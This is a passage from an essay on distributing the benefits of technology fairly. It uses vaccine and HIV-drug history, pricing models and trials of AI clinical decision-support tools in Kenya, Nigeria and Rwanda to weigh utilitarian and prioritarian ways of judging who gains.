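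Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting COVAX's target of 20% coverage in poorer countries would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and that meeting WHO's target of 40% in every country would have prevented about 600,000. Both scenarios assume extra doses. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead examines sharing the doses that existed. It estimates that if every country had vaccinated the same proportion of its people at the same time, about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones. High-income countries could have avoided much of that rise by keeping restrictions for longer, but the model leaves out the harm this would have done to jobs and schooling.

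The benefit of vaccines depended heavily on when poor countries received them. In Moore and colleagues' model, most of the benefit of sharing vanished if rich countries waited until they had offered two doses to everyone over 40, because by then the virus had already spread through many poor countries. Gozzi and colleagues studied 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries, keeping the number of doses the same but starting each country's vaccinations on the same day as the United States. Starting one to four months earlier would have averted between 6% and 50% of deaths, depending on the country. With more doses and the American rate of vaccination, the range was 54% to 94%.

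### Early buyers

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for letting the rich go first, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). New goods usually begin as luxuries. The rich buy them while they are expensive and unreliable, which pays for the experiments that later make them cheap. Hayek applied this to countries too, and thought poor countries had better prospects because the West had pulled so far ahead.

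This works partly through practice in manufacturing. If the cost of a device falls by 20% each time total output doubles, five doublings bring it from $500 to $164. Early buyers can also pay for factories. Suppose that in the two-country case, only 60 million doses would exist without A's money, and A's advance orders raise the number to 100 million. Using average risks again, B could save 180,000 lives with all 60 million doses. If A keeps 25 million of the 100 million, B gets 75 million and saves 225,000. Both countries are then better off, which would satisfy even Rawls's difference principle. But if A keeps 50 million, B saves only 150,000 lives, fewer than it would have without A's help. The argument justifies A in keeping at most the 40 million doses it added.

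A funder can also pay for a good without being the first to use it, as donors do through advance market commitments. A could finance the factory and let B's high-risk residents go first. Hayek's argument explains why someone has to pay early, but whoever pays has to go first only if nobody will pay on other terms. Whether public money is available on other terms is partly a political choice.

HIV treatment shows both the strength and the weakness of Hayek's argument. From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV infection in rich countries from a usually fatal disease into a chronic one, at more than $10,000 per patient per year. Sales in rich countries helped pay for the drugs. But millions of people died in the seven years that followed, and at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the roughly 6 million people in developing countries who needed the drugs were taking them.

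The price fell that far because companies copied the drugs, not because rich patients had bought enough of them. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla, which made copies without paying for the original research, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. Activists and governments then fought for the right to buy such copies, and new international funds paid for them. Price was not the only obstacle. Some officials argued that African patients would not take the pills on schedule, but Edward Mills and colleagues found in 2006 that patients in African studies had kept to their treatment at least as well as those in North America. South Africa's president doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people had died because of the country's delay in providing treatment. Patients got the drugs sooner mostly because people worked to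 widen access rather than waiting for the technology to get cheaper.

### Charging people different prices

In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Korinek and Schnidman find that the developer of a transformative technology can usually do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits, and that it can charge less in poor countries to help people in special need.

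In a hypothetical example, an AI diagnosis costs a company $1 to provide. A million rich patients would each pay up to $50 for it, 4 million middle-income patients up to $10, and 5 million poor patients up to $2.

| Price | Patients served | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for everyone | 1 million | $49 million |
| $10 for everyone | 5 million | $45 million |
| $2 for everyone | 10 million | $10 million |
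| $1 for everyone | 10 million | None |
| $50, $10 or $2, depending on the group | 10 million | $90 million |

A company that must charge everyone the same price will choose $50 and turn away nine in ten patients, all of whom would have paid more than the diagnosis costs to provide. Donating its $49 million profit might help some of them, but charging $1 would help them all directly. If the company can charge each of the three groups a different price, it serves everybody and earns more than it could with any single price. It could give up part of that profit to lower all three prices.

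Charging buyers different prices works only if they can't resell. A trader who buys pills for $2 and sells them for $40 would ruin the scheme, and people can resell access to an AI model too. Governments in rich countries may also demand the lowest price a company charges anywhere, which gives the company a reason not to offer a low price to anyone.

Low prices also don't determine who goes first in a shortage. If the company has enough computing power for only 5 million diagnoses, it will earn the most, $85 million, by serving only the rich and middle-income patients. Charging everyone $1 would produce a queue, which would favour people with fast connections and free time. To reach the poorest patients now, the company would have to reserve capacity for them. Reserving half would cut its profit to $65 million, a cost of $20 million, or $8 for each poor patient served.

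### Health workers first

A nurse who stays healthy can treat other people, so vaccinating her can save more lives than her own. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 nurses would each miss two weeks of work if unvaccinated, and each absence would lead to 0.2 deaths on average because nobody can replace her. Vaccinating all 1,000 would save about 20 patients. Giving the same doses to old people with a 1 in 100 risk of dying from the disease would save 10 lives. The nurses should then go first, even on the priority view, unless the old people are far worse off than the patients.

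If the hospital can call in replacements, or if masks and gowns already protect its nurses, the number of lives saved may fall from 20 to almost none. Emanuel and colleagues make this point about rich countries, and add that allocating doses by number of health workers would favour those countries because they have more of them. WHO's fixed 3% avoids that problem. The argument is therefore strongest for nurses in places that have few of them, and those places were among the last to get vaccines in 2021.

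### Research and investment before use

Korinek and Schnidman also find that using transformative AI for research and investment before consumption can increase growth and welfare. Suppose a laboratory can use a year's computing power either to run a diagnostic service that averts 100,000 DALYs or to find a way to run it with half the computing power. If it chooses research, it averts nothing in the first year and 200,000 DALYs in every later year. By the end of the second year, it has averted as many DALYs as it would have by running the original service from the start, and after that it has averted more.

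The same calculation would support another year of research each time the laboratory expected to halve the cost again. A laboratory that always followed it might never serve a patient, so the plan needs a start date for service. Patients who fall ill in the first year and die before service starts also get nothing from the later gains. A utilitarian can accept that trade-off, but it is much harder to justify to those patients, especially if they are the worst-off.

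A foundation with money instead of computing power faces a similar choice between giving now and investing first. Waiting is better if

p × R ÷ c > w,

where p is the chance that the money eventually reaches poor people, R is how many times over it has grown, c is how many times more it then costs to avert a DALY, and w is how many times more a DALY counts now than later. At a return of 5% a year for 20 years, R is 2.65. If p is 0.6 and costs don't change, the left side is about 1.6. A utilitarian with w = 1 should wait. A prioritarian who uses e = 1, and expects the later recipients to be twice as well off as today's, has a w of 2 and should give now.

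If AI led to rapid growth of 18% a year, R would be about 27 after 20 years. But growth that fast would probably also use up the cheapest ways of helping. If averting a DALY came to cost ten times as much, the left side would fall back to about 1.6. People who focus only on investment returns can easily overlook c and p, the least certain numbers in the formula.

### Whether poor countries would catch up

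The case for growth first assumes that gains in the leading economies will spread. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The essay argues that AI could widen such gaps much faster.

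In one model, an economy is a set of tasks, and each task goes to a machine once the machine is cheaper than hiring a person. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. The same robot loses $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans for machines and often lack reliable electricity, so they automate later. The lag is the number of times machine costs must halve to close the cost gap, multiplied by the years each halving takes. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years.

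If a poorer country stays a fixed number of years behind a richer one, the income gap between them widens when growth speeds up. A country ten years behind another on the same path has 18% less income if both grow at 2% a year, 39% less at 5%, and 81% less at 18%. Coefficient Giving's essay uses the 18% rate for a fully automated economy. In its main scenario, average income in developing countries outside China ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The essay values each year cut from the lag at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

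These numbers depend on the assumed growth rate. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected about 5% annual growth in 2050, and economists expected less. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its conclusion also depends on robots that can do most physical work. Without them, poor countries with many young workers could specialise in the jobs that machines can't do. The comparison is with adopting AI immediately, so people in poor countries still become much richer than they are now, but years later. Anyone who dies of a treatable disease in the meantime gets none of that benefit.

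Whether the gap later closes depends on what drives growth. Ideas that anyone can copy would help poor countries catch up, while growth that depends on expensive machines could preserve the gap. If AI's boost to the leading economies fades, poor countries will eventually catch up, but an earlier start would still give them many better years.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe a worse possibility, in which some poor countries become poorer. Many poor countries depend on exporting natural resources or the products of cheap labour, and AI may reduce demand for both. Suppose that resource exporters earn 20% of a world output of 100. If AI raises output to 150 but halves their share, their income falls from 20 to 15. A government could tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but no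 institution can do that across borders. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, people in those countries would become poorer while they waited to benefit from AI, and aid or cheap access would have to make up that loss before it left them better off.

### When waiting serves the poor

Going later can be better for the worst-off only if early use adds to what they will eventually get, as A's orders did when they paid for 40 million extra doses. The extra benefit also has to arrive in time for people who are just as badly off. Emanuel and colleagues ask whether a harm is irreversible, how devastating it is, and whether anyone can compensate for it later, which are good tests here too. Nobody can compensate a child who has died of malaria, while a school that gets an AI tutor two years late can make up some of the loss.

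People who wait also need some assurance that their turn will come. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that those who control the AI economy may become powerful enough to avoid paying meaningful taxes by the time others ask for a share. The advance pledges in *The Windfall Clause* could help, though a very powerful firm might still break its promise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* favors widening people's opportunities to benefit from AI early on, so that less depends on sharing profits afterwards. That seems safer for the poor when early access is cheap to provide, but when it is expensive, as with robots or new hospitals, a binding promise of money may be the best they can get.

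The pandemic also offers warning signs that a promised later benefit is not coming. One is that those served first begin a second round before others have had their first. High-income countries administered most of the world's booster doses in late 2021 and early 2022, when most poorer countries were still far behind on initial vaccinations. Another is that deadlines pass without consequences. WHO wanted every country to reach 40% coverage by the end of 2021, but Gozzi and colleagues report that by October 2022 only half of lower-middle-income countries and one in ten low-income countries had done so. Donations that serve the donor's interests are a weaker sign, since even an earmarked dose can save a life, but vaccines that arrive shortly before they expire suggest that the donor is getting rid of surplus stock.

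An AI company might keep launching better models for its existing customers while its service for poor countries stays a pilot project. It might also cut prices in rich markets and oppose cheaper copies elsewhere, as drug companies did with HIV treatment. A company that promises to serve poor countries once it has more computing power could state how much more it needs and what share it will then set aside for them, so that outsiders can tell when it should keep its promise.

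## Getting AI tools to poor patients and measuring who gained

Suppose an AI company offers a free health assistant to every clinic in a poor country. A patient gains only if her clinic has electricity and a connection, the assistant works in her language, its advice fits local diseases and equipment, a health worker acts on good advice, and the medicine is in stock. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) lists three conditions: tools that work in every language, local data, and local people with the expertise and access to use and shape the tools. An assistant could meet all three and still recommend a drug that is out of stock.

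### How the losses multiply

In this invented example, each percentage is the share of patients who get past a step, out of those who reach it.

| Step | City patients | Village patients |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has power and a connection | 95% | 60% |
| The assistant works in the patient's language | 95% | 70% |
| The advice fits local conditions | 90% | 75% |
| The health worker acts on it | 70% | 50% |
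| The medicine is in stock | 90% | 50% |
| All five | 51% | 8% |

Every step works at least half as well in the village as in the city, but a village patient's chance of benefiting is less than a sixth of a city patient's. Improving one step would close little of this gap. If the assistant worked as well in the village's language as in the city's, a village patient's chance would rise from 8% to only 11%. If the village pharmacy were as well stocked as the city's, it would rise to 14%, and patients who never use AI would benefit too.

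National averages can hide who loses out. If 80% of clinics have power and 80% have medicines, multiplying the two suggests that 64% have both. But if the same clinics lack both, the true figure is 80%. More patients then benefit than the 64% estimate implies, but the remaining 20% of clinics have neither, so a donor who supplies only power or only medicines doesn't help their patients.

Counting users misses most of these losses. In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues studied a chatbot for parents and other caregivers in three countries. They warn that enrolment can greatly overstate access when people have to keep using a tool to benefit from it. Comparisons of AI use between rich and poor countries have the same weakness.

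Estimates of the language gap vary widely. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, gave the example of a model that might have an error rate of around 6% in English and 60% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, according to Business Day. The real gap depends on the model and the task. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in Rwanda. Experts scored answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses to questions collected from 101 community health workers. Four of the models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale in Kinyarwanda than in English, and they still beat the clinicians. The fifth produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

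The Rwandan test was easier than real use, where nobody would screen the recordings or correct the transcripts. Nurses first rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recorded questions for faults such as missing details or inaudible sound, and linguists corrected the transcripts before the models answered.

Models can also lack local knowledge. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In one record, the model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. In another, it misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. False or inaccurate content of this kind appeared in 3.4% of the records.

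Training on local data can help. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health in Nigeria. After the training, critical issues in the model's answers fell by half, although its overall score rose by only 4.9%. The researchers work for HelpMum, which makes the tool, so an outside test would be more convincing.

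### Trials in clinics

An early large study of language models in everyday primary care took place at 15 Penda clinics in 2025. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians to use AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to read a red warning before they can continue.

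*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool. Outside physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 50%. Eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers.

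Much of the improvement depended on Penda's own work. In the first month the system was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and they often left red warnings unresolved. Treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that received only the software might see little of this improvement.

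A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was designed to measure patients' health. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

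AI Consult clearly improved the notes in this trial too. The odds that reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. The improvement may not have shown up in patients' health partly because few patients in either group did badly. Reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits or more, but only about one patient in 50 in this trial had a treatment failure. Most errors that reviewers find in notes probably do no harm within two weeks, though a missed case of high blood pressure could cause a stroke years later.

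The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest reduction, so it couldn't rule out a modest benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each failure prevented cost about $8 in model fees. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, but a better model wouldn't fix drug shortages at pharmacies.

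*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading notes can be. At two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote care plans and revised them after AI feedback. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which one the AI had influenced. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

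The health workers said the AI improved care for 95% of patients. Academic physicians who saw only the written records of 59 selected patients agreed that it helped, finding that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. Physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance. In the main sample, the examining physicians estimated that patients would lose an average of 42 days of healthy life by following an unrevised plan. AI feedback reduced this loss by about six days, but the uncertainty range included a harmful effect.

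One explanation is that reviewers and models can judge only what the health worker wrote down. If she doesn't notice a stiff neck, nobody reading her notes can suspect meningitis. But giving the model the symptoms the physicians had recorded closed only a small part of the gap between the two sets of plans. The academics may also have been better at judging long-term risks, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. Because the physicians treated everyone, the study couldn't test which plans would have made patients healthier.

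### Harms and the people who use the tools

Human oversight doesn't reliably remove bad advice. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and did only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. In the safety review of an earlier version of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses, or 7.8%. Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of these. The tool reduced risks in the clinicians' own notes in 118 cases, only about a fifth of those where reviewers had found a safety concern. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. In the later randomised trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, but a trial of that size could miss rare harms.

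Good advice often went unused as well. During the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases. The experts thought 72% of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Training may help clinicians choose better. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 58 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others. According to LUMS, the Lahore university behind the study, all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, so the trial doesn't show how much the training contributed. The model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, but physicians outscored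 it in 31% of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and context that it seems to have missed. Like the Rwandan questions, the written cases tested reasoning and couldn't show whether patients' health would improve.

A correct answer leads more directly to better health for tuberculosis, because drugs can cure it. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* describes AI use at three public health facilities in Chhattisgarh, India, where most patients belong to tribal groups with high rates of the disease. The software flagged 363 of 2,745 X-rays, and doctors confirmed tuberculosis in 162 of those patients. Twenty of the 162 had no symptoms, so they might otherwise have gone untreated for months. Reported cases rose by 80% compared with the same months a year earlier. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes may explain part of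 the rise. Patients also still had to receive and finish treatment to benefit.

*Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a 2026 review, found no randomised evaluation in Africa in which an AI tool had improved health outcomes. It suggests that AI will help most where it relieves a specific shortage, such as a lack of specialists to read X-rays. Jalota and Moshfegh (2026) have registered a randomised study in low-income communities in Mumbai, *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India*. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations support further evaluations through J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*. The Gates Foundation now pays for both AI tools and tests of them, which could tempt researchers to please it. However, it also helped fund the discouraging Nigerian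 study.

### Horizon1000 and the language coalition

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities in several African countries by 2028. The $50 million commitment, or $50,000 per clinic, combines funding, technology and technical support, according to Bill Gates's *Expanding access to health care through AI*. Nairametrics' *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, OpenAI to deploy AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide the technology and the foundation will manage relations with governments. The first projects cover maternal care, disease detection and the efficiency of rural clinics.

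Eight months later, Horizon1000 was still a pilot that trained health workers in Rwandan clinics. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* reports that Suzman expected the pilot to include other African countries "soon", but gives no count of clinics reached or patients helped. It is too early to call the programme a failure, especially since Penda needed about a year and two versions of its tool before its large study.

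The two donors chose AI and primary care as the focus and plan to work out the details with African leaders. Rwanda's government was already keen and had opened its own AI health centre in Kigali. According to Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* (2026), the partners chose Rwanda for its record in digital health, well-coordinated health system and readiness to use AI. Kenya is a possible later site for similar reasons. Starting where success is likely makes sense on the total-benefit view, and a working model could later help poorer places. But choosing countries by readiness puts people with the weakest health systems last, so a prioritarian would want a date by which the programme will reach them.

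The foundation announced its language coalition in September 2026. The coalition's 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, aim to reach more than 3 billion people over five years by coordinating work on languages that AI handles badly. The foundation warned that when a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could translate this as "thrown away water", which might hide an emergency. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's beneficial deployments, said the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

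At its launch, the coalition had commitments but no results of its own. Some of its members' work predates it, such as Google's project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across India. TimesLIVE reports that members were still deciding how to govern the coalition, that a secretariat would track their promises, and that the foundation might encourage them to fill gaps. The foundation and the companies therefore have a lot of influence over which languages come first. If they start with the largest languages, they will reach 3 billion people fastest, but speakers of small languages, who may be poorer, will wait longest. The Mozilla Data Collective gives communities more control by letting them share their language data on their own terms.

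### Whether AI replaces doctors and aid

Governments could treat AI as a reason not to hire doctors, and donors could use it to make aid cuts look less harmful. Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that Horizon1000 launched about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, and that nobody has tested whether AI can make up for lost aid. Clinics also need reliable power and internet, and earlier technology projects have struggled to survive after their initial funding ran out.

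Gates replies that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers and that no realistic amount of hiring could close the gap soon. At the current pace, Rwanda would need 180 years to reach the recommended number. He says the tools will support staff rather than replace them. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he warns that waiting until rich countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. Suzman says the foundation is still pressing the American government to restore its leadership on aid. Gates has acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry.

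The shortage is a good reason to try AI in a clinic that has no doctor and won't get one, but it doesn't show that AI is the best use of additional money. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' health. No AI tool has yet been shown to improve both in such a trial in Africa. If a nurse costs $5,000 a year, $50 million would pay for more than three nurses per clinic for three years. However, OpenAI's technical help can't be used to pay salaries, and the nurses would still need to be paid after those three years.

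Model fees also understate the cost of AI. Rutunda and colleagues consider a service for Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers, each asking one question every working day. At the prices they used, answering in Kinyarwanda would cost about $66,000 a year. Having experts check every answer would cost more than $13 million, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their evaluators. A health ministry could reduce that cost by checking only a sample, but it would still have to pay for phones, repairs and training. A fair comparison with nurses or text-message reminders should include all of these costs.

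### Judging success under each rule

Someone who wants AI to reach the most people would judge a programme by how many people benefit from it and would otherwise have gone without. The number of active accounts is at best an upper limit on that figure. Someone who wants to do the most good would count the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted compared with what would have happened without the programme. For someone who prioritises the worst-off, a practical measure is the health gained by the poorest fifth of the population.

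Suppose a country of 10 million people introduces a health assistant and hopes to reach 2.5 million people and avert 25,000 DALYs. These invented results divide the population into fifths of 2 million people each:

| Fifth of the population | People reached | DALYs averted per 1,000 people reached | DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 1,000,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Second richest | 800,000 | 10 | 8,000 |
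| Middle | 600,000 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Second poorest | 400,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Poorest | 200,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Everyone | 3,000,000 | 9 | 27,000 |

The programme beats both targets, but the poorest fifth get less than 1% of the health gains. They make up 7% of the people reached, so a report that counted poor users without measuring their health gains would make the programme look fairer than it is. Most of the shortfall arises after they start using the assistant, for example when they can't get the medicine it recommends.

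A prioritarian might still choose the assistant. Suppose the alternative is a village service that averts 15,000 DALYs, all in the poorest fifth, and that lifetime health rises in equal steps from 50 healthy years in the poorest fifth to 70 in the richest. Under Atkinson's formula, the village service is better only if e, which sets the priority given to the worse-off, is above about 2.3. Someone who gives them less priority would choose the assistant for its larger total. Judging programmes only by gains to the poorest fifth is therefore stricter than the priority view requires, and a funder should report gains for every fifth so that others can apply their own weights.

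Evaluators can estimate which fifth of the country by wealth a patient belongs to by asking about her home and possessions and comparing her answers with a national survey. They should not treat the poorest fifth of a clinic's patients as the poorest fifth of the country, because those patients may be better off than people who never come. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that Penda serves people of all incomes, including many from informal settlements. But insurance paid for more than half of the visits in Penda's 2025 study, and all the clinics were in Nairobi, so readers can learn little from it about poor villagers.

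Researchers can also study AI use in programs that enroll people because they are poor. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes people in rural Rwanda who received cash and access to a chatbot, and who used the chatbot to plan businesses and deal with family conflicts. The charity also found design gaps that limited who could benefit. To find out what the chatbot added, an evaluator would need to compare these recipients with a group that received only cash.

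Measuring health separately for each fifth of patients, from poorest to richest, takes very large trials. The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting modest changes in rare outcomes such as death would need more than 100,000 patients. Detecting the same change in the poorest fifth alone could take a trial of half a million if patients came equally from all five groups. A cheaper approach is to follow poor patients through the steps that lead to better health. For tuberculosis, an evaluator could count how many of the poorest patients get a correct diagnosis, receive the drugs and finish the course, then compare those numbers with the numbers from similar clinics that don't have the tool.
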